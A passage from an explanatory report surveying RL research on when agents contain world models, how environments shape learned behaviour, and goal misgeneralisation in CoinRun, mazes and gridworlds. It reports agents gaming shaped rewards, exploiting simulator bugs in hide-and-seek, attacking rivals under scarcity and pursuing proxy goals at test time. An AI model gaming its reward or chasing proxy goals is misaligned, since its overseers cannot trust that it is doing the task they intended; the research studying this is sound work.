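The onlooker raises $k$ one step at a time and sees the robot change arms at 7, which gives an estimate of 7/10. In general, an optimal agent switches at the median number of successes, which is always within 1 of the average. In this example, even a suboptimal robot would have to switch at 7 if its failure rate were below about 0.38, because betting on the less likely alternative would lower its chance of success too much.

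Each push uses two sub-goals, one for reaching the door and pushing it and one for the result, and the signal at the start uses one more. So $N$ pushes make a goal of depth $n = 2N+1$. Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate $\hat{P}$ of any transition probability $P$ satisfies

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The onlooker can infer from the switching point $k^*$ that the chance of at least $k^*$ successes and the chance of at most $k^*$ successes are each no less than $(1-\delta)/(2-\delta)$. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much probability can lie far from an average, then limits the distance between $k^*$ and the true average $NP$.

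If $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 0.24 at $n = 11$ (five pushes) and about 0.07 at $n = 101$ (fifty pushes). A very unreliable agent with $\delta = 0.9$ gives the same 0.07 only if the guarantee extends to depth 901. The bound is weak for rare events. If $P = 0.01$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $n = 101$, the bound is about 0.015, which is larger than $P$ itself, so an agent can meet this standard without knowing that an action goes wrong one time in a hundred.

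The result does not apply to agents that handle only one-step goals. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to reach the target immediately, but not how likely that action is to work. If two doors open with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, the agent picks the first, and it would do the same if the probabilities were 0.2 and 0.1. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of an optimal one-step agent places no limit on any transition probability. Their proof uses environments where every action has the same effects, so any policy is optimal whatever the probabilities are. A one-step horizon therefore removes the need for a world model, as well as the tendency to seek power.

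They also tested the extraction procedure in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour. With goals of depth up to 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's condition did not hold, yet the procedure still worked. But they had built these agents to learn a model and plan with it. The experiment therefore shows that an observer can recover a model from an agent's choices, but it does not show whether an agent built without a model would acquire one.

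Doing well at new goals requires less knowledge than doing well after changes to the environment. Transition probabilities are enough to plan for any goal in a fixed world, but they usually don't show which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. So an agent could pursue every goal optimally without knowing whether storms move the barometer or the barometer causes storms, but it would need to know this to keep doing well after someone jammed the needle.

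### Randomising agents, hidden states and simpler goals

The original proof assumes that the agent never randomises and can see the full state. Cifuentes (2026) drops both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

For agents that randomise, the result holds only if $\delta$ is below one half. A robot that chooses its arm by tossing a coin succeeds half the time whatever $k$ is, which is always at least half the best possible chance. Its failure rate on these goals is therefore one half, but its choices contain no information about the door. When $\delta$ is below one half, the onlooker looks for the point where the agent starts to favour the other arm, and the error bound is looser. For $P = 0.5$, $\delta = 0.1$ and fifty pushes, the bound is about 0.12 instead of 0.07.

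Surprisingly, the result extends to partial observability, even if every state looks the same to the agent. This is because the goals have no time limit. An agent that moves at random will eventually reach the right state and take the right action there, as often as the goal requires. Moving at random is therefore optimal after the first action, and only that action, the initial bet, requires knowledge. The goals are also about the true states, so the agent can achieve one without noticing. Cifuentes points out that if goals referred to observations instead, an agent in a world where everything looks the same could be optimal without knowing the dynamics, and that a penalty for taking too long might also break the result.

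This also weakens the natural reading of the original theorem. The theorem extracts an agent's knowledge of odds, which the agent could have without being able to navigate efficiently.

Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. "At most seven openings in ten pushes" covers 968 different sequences of openings and failures, but two sequences are enough. The onlooker can ask the robot either to raise its left arm and then have the door open $r$ times in a row, or to raise its right arm and then have the door fail to open once. With $P = 0.7$, an optimal robot chooses the openings at $r = 3$, where their chance is 0.34 against 0.30 for the failure, and chooses the failure at $r = 4$, where the chance of the openings falls to 0.24. These two choices place $P$ between 0.68 and 0.72. In general, the error shrinks roughly as $\log n / n$, faster than the $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the original bound.

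### What one reward reveals

Most reinforcement-learning agents maximise a single reward and don't take compound goals as instructions. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculate that an optimal policy for one reward reveals exactly $n \log_2 m$ bits about its environment, where $n$ is the number of states (no longer depth) and $m$ is the number of actions. This holds for any reward that varies from state to state.

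The proof is a symmetry argument like those in the theorems on power-seeking. For any two policies, we can swap the effects of the two actions they choose in each state where they differ. The second policy then has the same effects in the new environment as the first had in the old one. Every policy is therefore optimal in an equal share of possible environments, apart from a negligible set with ties. There are $m^n$ policies that fix one action per state, so learning which is optimal narrows the possible environments by a factor of $m^n$.

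For a world with 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits, or roughly six characters of plain text. A full description of the dynamics would take 1,900 independent probabilities, so an agent can do one task perfectly without knowing most of its environment. The 46 bits are also the length of the policy written as a list of actions. Once the reward is fixed, every action in that list depends on the environment.

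The calculation assumes that the policy is exactly optimal, sees the full state and has no memory or randomness. It also assumes that all possible dynamics are equally likely beforehand, or at least that relabelling the actions doesn't change how likely they are. Without this last assumption, the result can fail. For example, if the only possible environments are mazes without loops and only escape counts, wall-following is optimal in all of them, so learning that a robot follows walls reveals nothing about which maze it is in.

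### Which environments make a model worth having

A world model is most useful when a fixed set of responses isn't enough. *What Environment Properties Select Agents For World-Modeling?*, a LessWrong post, assumes that actions that work in one situation tend to work in similar ones. A system with limited memory can then store good responses to a range of situations and use the closest match. This fails if the environment is so varied that most situations are too different from any stored example, even when the examples are well chosen. The system then does better if it works out the state of the world and computes a response. The post doesn't claim that such environments also favor systems that search for the best action, because a system might calculate its response from the state more directly.

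Wentworth (2021) argues in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that limited memory can also force an optimal regulator to build a model of its environment when the regulator learns its task late. Suppose a robot explores a building, can keep only a short summary, and learns afterwards what it has to fetch. If the possible errands are so varied that every fact about the building matters for at least one of them, the summary must contain all those facts, and a summary of minimal size will contain nothing else. If the robot knew its errand from the start, it could store just one route.

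When environments differ in hidden ways, an agent needs memory to act well, but not necessarily a map. Suppose two buildings have identical junctions, but the correct turn is left in one and right in the other. On the way to the junction, a robot passes a red wall in one building and a blue wall in the other. Yamin and colleagues prove that an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both buildings must have different memories in each when it reaches the junction. They measure the difference on a scale from 0, where the distributions of memories are identical, to 1, where they never overlap. Suppose also that every good policy reaches the junction, that a wrong turn there reduces the reward by 1, and that rewards at that point are discounted by a factor of 0.9. If the agent falls short of the optimum by at most 0.09 in each building, the difference is at least 0.8.

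The agent could satisfy this theorem with one bit of memory, for the colour of the wall. If the same turn were good enough in both buildings, it wouldn't need even that. Yamin and colleagues derive a model of the local dynamics, but only by also assuming that the agent's memory is enough to estimate the values of a further set of goals. They choose goals whose values are themselves predictions of the next state, so the assumption already contains most of the conclusion.

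### Recoverable information and a model in use

Richens and colleagues say explicitly that their theorem shows that the policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Suppose the robot at the sticky door follows a printed list, raising its right arm when $k$ is between 0 and 6 and its left arm when $k$ is 7 or more. An onlooker can recover 0.7 from the robot's choices, although no part of the robot represents that number or calculates with it. A long enough list could cover every goal in the theorem, so the result doesn't settle the agent structure problem.

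Evidence that an agent uses a model has to come from its internal workings. Researchers train a second program, called a probe, to read the state of the environment from a network's activations. Some have found maps this way in the memory of agents trained to navigate. Researchers can then alter the activations and check whether the agent acts as if the environment had changed. The extraction procedure needs no access to the network and no training, but it can miss what probing would find, because an agent that knows its environment well but plans badly may fail the performance test.

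The performance test is also very demanding. For each transition probability, the proof uses only about $n$ of the goals up to depth $n$. The world with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 transition probabilities. With fifty attempts per goal, an onlooker who halves the range of possible thresholds with each question needs about six questions per probability, or 12,000 in all. The agent must meet the standard on every question.

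The goals themselves are a bigger problem. Harwood and colleagues call them unnatural and note that succeeding at them is equivalent to modelling the individual transition probabilities. An agent asked to bet on whether a door will open more than seven times in ten needs to know the odds, so it isn't surprising that the odds can be inferred from its bets. Richens and colleagues' conclusion that there is no model-free path to general agents goes further than the proof, because an agent could be very good at cooking, driving and writing software but poor at such bets. They expect that other sets of simple tasks would also be enough, and a proof for tasks that people give to agents would make the conclusion much stronger.

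The assumption that the agent can get from any state to any other also excludes some important environments. In the theorems on power-seeking, shutdown is a state the agent can never leave. The world-model theorem doesn't apply to environments with such a state, so it doesn't guarantee that even a highly capable agent knows which of its actions would lead to shutdown.

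## Experiments that change one feature of a small world

Theorems about optimal behaviour apply only to agents that meet their conditions, and few trained agents do. To find out what training produces, researchers build small simulated worlds, train agents in versions that differ in one feature, and compare how the agents behave. If the learning algorithm stays the same and a difference in behaviour persists across random starting points (seeds), the changed feature caused it. That conclusion holds only for the world and algorithm tested. A feature that makes a small network more aggressive in a grid world might have no effect, or the opposite effect, on a much larger system, so the larger system has to be tested directly.

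### A cue at the start of a corridor

The T-maze is the simplest demonstration of how hidden information affects behaviour. An agent sees a red or blue lamp at the start, walks down a corridor of identical cells and reaches a junction. Red means that the reward is on the left, and blue means that it is on the right. The lamp is now out of view, so the junction looks the same in both cases. A policy without memory can only turn left with some fixed probability $p$. If the two colours are equally common, its chance of success is

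$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,p + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

whatever $p$ is. A policy that stores one bit, the colour of the lamp, succeeds every time. If the designer moves the lamp to the junction, the policy without memory succeeds every time too, and the stored bit is worth nothing.

*Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to Bakker, who used it in 2001 to test long-term recall in recurrent networks. A recurrent network's memory is a set of numbers that it carries from each step to the next.

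Lengthening a corridor changes what networks learn, even though the best policy stays the same. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (2026) describes networks trained to copy an expert in corridors of 5 to 80 cells, with eight seeds for each length. When the cue carried one bit, the networks reliably retained it in corridors of up to 20 cells, but only three to six of the eight retained it at 40 and 80 cells. When there were four possible cues, which take two bits to store, six networks succeeded at 5 cells, four at 10, one at 20 and none at 40 or 80. The four-cue task needs only two bits of memory at every length, so the failures came from learning.

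The quality of an agent's memory also affects how it explores. In a T-maze from *More Than Irrational* (2025), the correct exit matches an object in a side room. A simulated agent with perfect memory looks at the object and goes straight to the matching exit. An agent with a 40 per cent chance of losing its memory learns to look for longer, and one with a 70 per cent chance goes back to check. An agent with no memory skips the side room and guesses, because looking at the object would not help it, though an onlooker might call this careless.

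Experiments on observability are easy to get wrong because other factors can affect scores more than how much of the state an agent sees. Tao and colleagues tested agents on simulated walking robots, hiding either the positions or the velocities of the robot's parts. More often than not, recurrent networks with partial information scored higher than memoryless networks with full information. The comparison changes both the information and the type of network, and the type of network evidently mattered more. Scores also depended on the width of the network and on how many copies of the environment ran in parallel during training. Tao and colleagues therefore recommend tasks in which more information about the state improves the score when other factors are roughly equal.

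### Maps in the memories of blind navigators

*Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) tests whether an agent without sight or touch would still build a map. The agent moved through digital replicas of real houses towards a point specified by coordinates relative to its start. It could step forward 25 centimetres, turn by 10 degrees or stop, and it sensed only changes in its own position and heading. Its network was an ordinary recurrent one with no component designed for mapping. The agent received rewards for getting closer to the target and for reaching it.

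In houses they had never been in, the blind agents reached the target 95.1 per cent of the time, about as often as an agent with a depth camera in an earlier study (94.0 per cent), but their routes were longer. On a scale where 100 means taking the shortest path every time, they scored 62.9 and the sighted agent scored 83.0. Without memory, the blind agents almost never arrived. Their performance improved with longer memory, up to about a thousand steps, in which they travelled 89 metres on average.

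The blind agents spent most of their time near walls, although they were rewarded for speed. Wijmans and colleagues suggested that this was because the agents could find obstacles only by bumping into them and because every house was effectively new to them. To test the second reason, they trained an agent in a single house with a fixed coordinate system. It memorised the shortest routes and didn't follow walls. It always reached the target in that house but never did in a new one, so wall-following depended on the range of situations in training. The blind agents also did more than follow walls. A hand-written rule that heads for the target and follows any wall in the way scored only 46, even when given the direction to turn at each wall.

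To look for a map, Wijmans and colleagues let one agent complete a journey, then copied its memory into a second agent at the same starting point. The second agent took shortcuts and scored 85.0, which was 13 points more than second agents that started with an empty memory. That gap is a fairer measure of the memory's value than the larger gap between the second agent and the first, which scored 62.9. Memories from an untrained network that had followed the same path gave no benefit, so the network had to learn to form a useful memory. The transplant helped equally on the return journey, which a simple record of turns would not explain.

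They also trained a separate network to draw floor plans from the agents' memories. Accuracy, measured as the area shared by the drawn and true plans divided by the area the two cover together, was 32.5 per cent for trained agents' memories and 12.5 per cent for untrained ones. The memories were selective and tended to lose information about detours. This fits the world-model theorems, in which what an agent must know depends on its tasks.

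Wijmans and colleagues found no conclusive evidence of floor plans when they applied the same method to the memories of agents with depth cameras. They conjecture that agents learn to build maps only when the problem has no easier solution, which is close to Brooks's point that the world is its own best model. But failing to decode a map is weak evidence that none exists, because sighted agents might store the layout in a form that the decoder couldn't read.

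### Foraging in a large world

A blind navigator has one destination. In ForageWorld, a simulated world that Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) built for *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, an agent has to keep itself alive. The world is a grid of 96 by 96 cells, of which the agent sees a window of 9 by 11. Cows gather in scattered patches that run out as the agent eats, lakes provide water, and predators chase the agent when they see it. Each new life takes place in a new layout. The reward at each step depends on four quantities, health, food, drink and energy, each with a halfway mark of 5:

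$$R = 0.1 \times \left(1 + \sum_{i=1}^{4} \operatorname{sign}(x_i - 5)\right)$$

The agent receives 0.5 when all four are above the mark and 0.3 when one falls below it. Nothing in the formula rewards exploring or remembering a place.

Trained recurrent agents nevertheless explored systematically. They walked loops out from the starting point and back, covering new directions each time, and later moved more directly between patches they had already found. Simmons-Edler and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the agents' choices of which patch to revisit. The agents favoured patches they had visited recently and patches where they had seen more cows, and avoided those where they had met more predators. They had no list of patches to consult, so this information had to come from their recurrent memory.

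A complex world was not enough to produce this competence. In the same world, a network without recurrence did much worse, and so did a recurrent network with 64 units instead of 512. Most of the experiments also trained the network to predict its position relative to where it started, an objective unrelated to food. Removing this objective reduced performance in large arenas but not in small ones.

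The extra position objective also affects the paper's claim that the agents plan implicitly. A simple decoder could predict an agent's position 50 to 100 steps later from its network's internal state, with better than chance accuracy. Without the position objective, accuracy fell to chance. The result therefore comes from networks trained directly to track location, though not to predict future locations. Planning also isn't the only explanation, since an agent's current position and habitual routes might predict where it will be 50 steps later. In an article about the work under the same title, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) acknowledge that behaviour alone can hardly distinguish planning from a simple heuristic or from step-by-step decisions based on memory. They report that agents needed memory to survive, while planning appeared only to help. Altering the internal state that encodes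 a destination would be a stronger test of planning.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues say the agents have no explicit world model, meaning that nobody built in a component for predicting the environment. The agents may still have a world model as this report uses the term.

One experiment changed only the field of view, so that agents saw what was in front of them instead of a window around them. Agents with the forward view explored further early in training and often searched small areas more densely, but final scores were similar. Researchers who record only reward can therefore miss differences in behaviour between environments.

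### Worlds that change and worlds that never reset

Most simulated environments return to a starting state every few hundred steps. A household robot isn't reset this way, so if it gets stuck in a corner, it stays there. In *Ecological Reinforcement Learning*, Co-Reyes, Sanjeev and colleagues (2020) asked which properties of a world make learning possible without resets. Their tasks included catching a deer after picking up an axe, making a salad from lettuce and carrots, and collecting wood and metal from factory workers to make an axe. The agent saw only part of a small grid and received a reward of 100 for each completed task. The researchers tested every agent in the original version of the task, where nothing moved at random, regardless of its training conditions.

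They varied two features, whether training included resets and whether the world changed by itself. In the changing version of the salad task, ingredients kept appearing at random places. The percentages of test tasks that agents solved were:

| Training world | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| Static | 0 | 12 |
| Changing | 70 | 95 |

Agents in the static world without resets kept getting stuck in corners or in areas with no ingredients. A changing world puts even an inactive agent in new situations, which works like a mild form of reset. In the factory task, an agent acting at random took 908 steps on average to reach its first reward when the workers stood still and 657 when they moved, though both figures varied widely between runs. Agents in the static world still struggled when trained with an established exploration method that gives them a bonus for novelty.

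Agents did worse when the probability of a random change at each step was 0.5 than when it was 0.1, perhaps because plans of several steps rarely work in a world that unstable. The effect of the random changes also differed between tasks. A deer that wanders is harder to catch than one that stands still, but a predator that wanders is less dangerous than one that gives chase. The benefit across tasks is therefore evidence that several different kinds of change can help.

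Co-Reyes and colleagues also made the training world easier, which they called *environment shaping*. In the hunting task, they added tame deer that walked towards the agent. As the agent ate these, only the deer that ran away were left, so the task became harder without any schedule. In the factory, helpful workers came to the agent at first and gradually stopped. This cut the average time an agent acting at random took to get its first reward to 407 steps.

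They explain that shaping splits one long sequence of lucky moves into shorter ones. Suppose a task has three stages, each requiring three correct moves in a row, with four moves to choose from. An agent acting at random completes all nine moves on average once in $4^9 = 262{,}144$ attempts. If the world first supplies the last stage ready-made, then the last two, the agent has to discover only three moves at a time, which takes about $3 \times 4^3 = 192$ attempts in all. In general, for $k$ stages of $H$ moves with $|A|$ available actions, the number of attempts falls from around $|A|^{kH}$ to around $k|A|^H$, assuming the agent retains each stage it has learned.

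The usual alternative to shaping the environment is to shape the reward by rewarding the agent for progress towards the task. Co-Reyes and colleagues tried two versions, and both produced odd behaviour. The first gave the agent a small penalty at each step, which grew with its distance from the next object it needed. In the hunting task, an agent trained this way walked up to the axe and then to the deer without touching either. The second version rewarded the agent once for picking up a useful object. One agent trained this way picked up the axe and stood still for the rest of the test. Another, in the axe-making task, repeatedly picked up and dropped the metal until time ran out, although only the first pick-up was rewarded. Agents trained in shaped environments finished comparable tasks within 15 steps.

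Someone who saw only the test runs might think the first hunter was afraid of deer or the metal-carrier was playing. The distance penalty explains the first hunter's behaviour fairly well, since it rewarded being near things. The dropped metal is harder to explain, because repeating the action gained nothing.

The main advantage of environment shaping is that it does not change the definition of success. It still requires a designer who knows what would help the agent and can provide it, which is easier in a simulated grid than in a real kitchen. Later researchers automated part of this work with algorithms that generate training levels.

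### Scarcity and aggression

Other agents are also part of an agent's environment, and how they behave depends partly on how plentiful resources are. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) studied this in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, using a game called Gathering. Two players collect apples, which give a reward of 1 each and grow back some time after being taken. A player can also fire a beam at its rival. Two hits remove the rival from the game for a while, but hitting it earns no reward directly.

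Leibo and colleagues varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a player stayed out of the game after being hit, then trained both players for 40 million steps. The players learned to fire often when apples were scarce or removal was long, and much less often when apples were plentiful or removal was brief.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose two players share a patch that yields 0.2 apples per step, and each gets 0.1. Removing the rival takes 5 steps of aiming and keeps it out for 25. The attacker loses 0.5 apples while aiming and gains 2.5 while the rival is out. Now suppose there are so many apples that each player picks as fast as it can, at 0.5 per step, with or without a rival. The attacker then loses 2.5 apples while aiming and gains none. The reward function is the same in both cases and includes nothing like hostility.

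In the second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey. When one wolf catches it, every wolf within a certain radius receives a reward, which is larger if both are there. A larger radius or group bonus led to more joint captures. Two styles of cooperation emerged: either the wolves found each other first and then hunted together, or one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner.

Game theorists usually describe such conflicts with a table of payoffs for a single choice to cooperate or defect. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each, but when a defector faces a cooperator, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Gathering and Wolfpack have no single action for cooperating, so a player has to learn a whole policy that is cooperative. Leibo and colleagues call a game of this kind a *sequential social dilemma* if the long-run payoffs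 of its cooperative and defecting policies meet the conditions for a dilemma. To check this, they took policies learned in peaceful and aggressive settings, played them against each other, and filled in the payoff table from the results. Both games produced Prisoner's Dilemmas, and Wolfpack also produced other types of dilemma.

When Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues changed the agents instead of the world, they found an effect that the payoff table does not capture. Larger networks defected more in Gathering but less in Wolfpack. Aiming a beam at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, and coordinating a hunt is harder than hunting alone, so in each game the extra capacity made the harder skill more common. Neither game alone can therefore show whether more capable agents are generally more aggressive or more cooperative. *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (2017), their summary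 of the research, suggests that such work may help people understand and control systems like the economy and traffic. Since the effect of network size reversed between two small games, that would depend heavily on choosing the right model.

Researchers still use these games. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) uses Gathering and Cleanup to test policies written by language models. In Cleanup, apples grow back only if someone gives up reward to clean a river.

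### Hide-and-seek

When opponents learn, each can keep changing the problem the other faces. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes two teams in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. Hiders earned reward for staying out of sight and seekers for seeing them, but neither team earned reward for touching objects.

The teams went through six stages, as each team's new strategy led the other to adapt. At first the seekers chased and the hiders ran. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders were building shelters from boxes and locking them in place. The seekers then learned to climb in using ramps, and the hiders responded by locking the ramps away beforehand. After about 380 million episodes, the seekers began climbing onto boxes and riding them across the floor to the shelter. They could do this because the simulator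 let agents move while standing on a box they were holding. The hiders eventually learned to lock every box before building their shelter.

*Emergent tool use*, OpenAI's summary of its own researchers' work, acknowledges that they hadn't known the environment allowed some of the agents' strategies. An agent's environment is the simulator as it actually runs, including its bugs, so agents that train long enough may find behaviour the designers never considered.

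The same summary suggests that agents adapting to each other may one day produce "extremely complex and intelligent behavior". The experiment offers some support, because a simple reward led to strategies that nobody had specified. But the strategies also depended on how the environment was designed. The designers had supplied objects that could be moved and locked, and fewer stages appeared when they reduced the random variation between episodes. Baker and colleagues also retrained the agents on five tests involving memory and the handling of objects. On three, the hide-and-seek agents learned faster and did better than agents without that experience, but on the other two they had no advantage. If hide-and-seek had taught them a general understanding of objects, it should have helped more consistently.

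Testing for such understanding requires a range of controlled tasks, which later platforms provide. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2025) describes one such platform, a virtual laboratory with 900 tasks based on experiments with animals, including tests of spatial reasoning and tool use.

### When agents copy each other

Agents can also affect each other without competing. *Social learning spontaneously emerges by searching optimal heuristics with deep reinforcement learning* (Ha and Jeong, 2023) describes 100 agents searching for good solutions to the same problem. Each solution was a string of 15 binary digits with a payoff. The effect of changing one digit depended on several others, so an agent that improved its solution one digit at a time often got stuck on a string that no single change could improve, even though better strings existed. At each of 200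 steps, an agent saw the solutions and payoffs of three randomly chosen neighbours and produced a new solution. All the agents used the same neural network, and each received reward only for its own payoffs.

Early in training the agents guessed at random. After about 1,500 rounds they copied the most common solution among their neighbours, and after about 2,500 they copied the best one. In the end they copied the best neighbour only if it was doing better than they were, and otherwise tried something random. The random guesses rarely helped the guesser, but they gave the group new solutions to copy. The final policy scored 83.0 on average, compared with 77.5 for the best of twelve standard strategies.

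The word "spontaneously" in the title needs qualification. Nobody rewarded copying directly, but the network received the frequency and payoff rank of each neighbour's solution as inputs, and learning took longer without them.

Ha and Jeong then trained agents in altered environments and measured how often an agent reproduced a digit of its best neighbour's solution when that neighbour was ahead. The last column below shows the chance of reproducing all 15 digits if each were copied independently at that rate.

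| Environment | Copying rate per digit | Chance of an exact copy |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.956 | 51% |
| Clustered network with fewer links | 0.986 | 81% |
| New landscape every 50 steps | 0.994 | 92% |
| Smoother landscape, 400 steps | 0.927 | 32% |

The agents with the highest and lowest copying rates did best in their own environments and markedly worse in each other's, so the difference between them was an adaptation, not noise. The rate was probably high in the changing landscape because agents had only 50 steps to benefit from a good solution before it lost its value. The other differences are harder to explain. The last environment is smoother and runs longer than the default, and the clustered network differs in both the number and arrangement of its links, so neither comparison isolates a single feature.

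All these agents were trained on a new landscape in every round. When Ha and Jeong used only one landscape or a small fixed set, the network converged on a single solution instead of learning a general way to search, much as the blind navigator trained in one house had memorised routes through that house.

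## Experiments on how training levels fix the goal an agent learns

Unlike the blind navigator trained in one house, agents trained on many levels usually keep their skills in new levels, but they may use those skills to pursue the wrong goal. The standard example is CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the left end of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for touching a coin. If the coin is always against the wall at the right end, "get the coin" and "go right" lead to the same behaviour and reward, however many levels the agent plays.

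"Go right" is then a proxy goal, which earns the same reward as the intended goal in most training situations but differs from it elsewhere. If the coin is placed elsewhere and the agent skilfully runs past it to reach the wall, the agent shows goal misgeneralisation. The reward function doesn't cause this error, since it rewards only collecting coins. Both goals belong to the training-compatible set that Krakovna and Kramar defined, and which one the agent learns depends on the network, the learning algorithm and chance.

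### Two levels in a hundred

Suppose that the coin lies somewhere else in 2 of every 100 training levels. An agent that goes for the coin collects all 100. An agent that runs right collects 98, and if it also bumps into one of the other two on the way, it collects 99. The two policies then differ by 1 per cent in training. If every coin lies somewhere else and the agent that runs right still bumps into half of them, it collects about 50 in 100.

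Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove a general version. They scale returns to lie between 0 and 1. A level is *distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls more than an amount $C$ short of the best return for the true goal. In all other levels, whatever is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. Let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing levels in training, $\beta$ their share after deployment, and $\varepsilon$ the distance from the best average return at which training may stop. If

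$$\alpha \le \varepsilon,$$

then some policy passes as adequately trained, pursues the proxy perfectly after deployment, and loses more than $\beta C$ there on average. With 2 per cent of levels distinguishing, training that stops within 2 per cent of the optimum can leave a pure proxy-follower.

The theorem establishes that this can happen, not that it will. It doesn't address which of the near-optimal policies a learner finds, and in the coin example there is some reason for optimism. Going for the coin costs nothing in the other 98 levels, so the odd two push the learner towards the coin and no other level pushes it back. (Training that favours levels with high regret would find the odd two and repeat them, which is the remedy that Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose.)

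### The founding demonstrations

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 CoinRun levels with the coin always at the end, then tested them on levels with the coin in random places. The agents still dodged the enemies and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin. When 2 per cent of the training levels, about 2,000, had randomly placed coins, agents went for the coin far more reliably, and randomising the coin in more levels improved this further.

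Langosco and colleagues made the coin invisible to measure how often an agent that ignored it would touch it by accident. Agents trained only with coins at the end of a level missed visible coins less often than invisible ones, so the coin had some influence on their behavior. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with a different network and learning algorithm and found almost no difference between visible and invisible coins. In that version, placing training coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough for agents to learn to find coins anywhere in it.

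A similar remedy worked less well in mazes. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. They then trained agents with the cheese placed at varying positions in a region around the corner. The agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. An agent that heads for the corner and only then looks for the cheese loses little reward if the cheese is always nearby, so these levels probably do little to separate the goal of reaching the cheese from the goal of reaching the corner. The degree to which each level separates the two goals matters, as well as the number of levels that separate them.

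In another maze, the agent picked up keys and used them to open chests, and only opening a chest earned a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key could open a chest. In testing there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, which delayed its reward. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed what it was carrying.

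Langosco and colleagues tested two parts of the same CoinRun agent, an *actor* that picks the actions and a *critic* that estimates how much reward will follow. The critic's estimates were highest near the end wall, and a coin there made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor ran straight through it all 114 times it got that far, although the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall. The critic had learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to go right, so the agent's goal was ambiguous even within one network.

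### Worlds that the agents themselves changed

In these demonstrations the researchers rearranged the level, but Shah and colleagues also found cases in which the agent created the unfamiliar situation by succeeding. In *Monster Gridworld*, an agent gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 when a monster catches it, unless it carries a shield, in which case the monster and the shield both disappear. The best policy is to collect shields while there are monsters and apples afterwards. Agents trained in 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around them. In 200-step tests, they often destroyed every monster and then kept collecting shields, so they ate fewer apples. Agents trained in 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained in 200-step episodes. Only the length of the training episodes differed, so the comparison isolates its effect. The agents trained on short episodes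 still ate some apples, so their failure was only partial.

*Tree Gridworld* has no resets and no separate test. An agent earns 1 for each tree it chops, in a world that holds up to ten trees. With $n$ trees standing, a new one appears with probability

$$r = \max\left(10^{-6},\; 0.3 \times \frac{\ln(1+n)}{\ln 11}\right)$$

A forest with nine trees gains a new one about every three or four steps, a forest with one tree gains another after about twelve, and an empty forest takes a million steps on average. At first the agent chopped so clumsily that chopping faster always increased its reward. It then became good enough to clear the forest, received almost no reward for a long time, and eventually learned to chop eagerly only when seven or more trees were standing. In versions where an empty forest could not regrow, the trees never came back after the agent cleared them.

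Shah and colleagues interpret the agent's clearing of the forest as pursuit of an unintended goal, chopping as fast as possible. But ignorance of the environment's dynamics explains the result equally well, because an agent that wanted as much wood as possible in the long run would make the same mistake if it had never encountered an empty forest.

Shah and colleagues' most convincing example is one they found rather than designed. An agent in a three-dimensional world had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, and it learned to follow a partner that knew the order. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a loss of capability. When they gave it a partner that always chose wrongly, it followed that partner skilfully and kept incurring penalties, even though its inputs included its past rewards. An agent acting at random would have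 done much better. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they built many of their other examples to produce the effect, so those examples don't indicate how common it is.

### Colour, shape and chance

A proxy can be a feature of an object rather than a place. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 runs, which suggests that its goal depended more on colour than on shape.

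Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents to study this. They noticed that shrinking the image for the network erased the line about half the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time, so they redrew both objects and used smaller mazes. Most agents still preferred a yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred the line when it was green.

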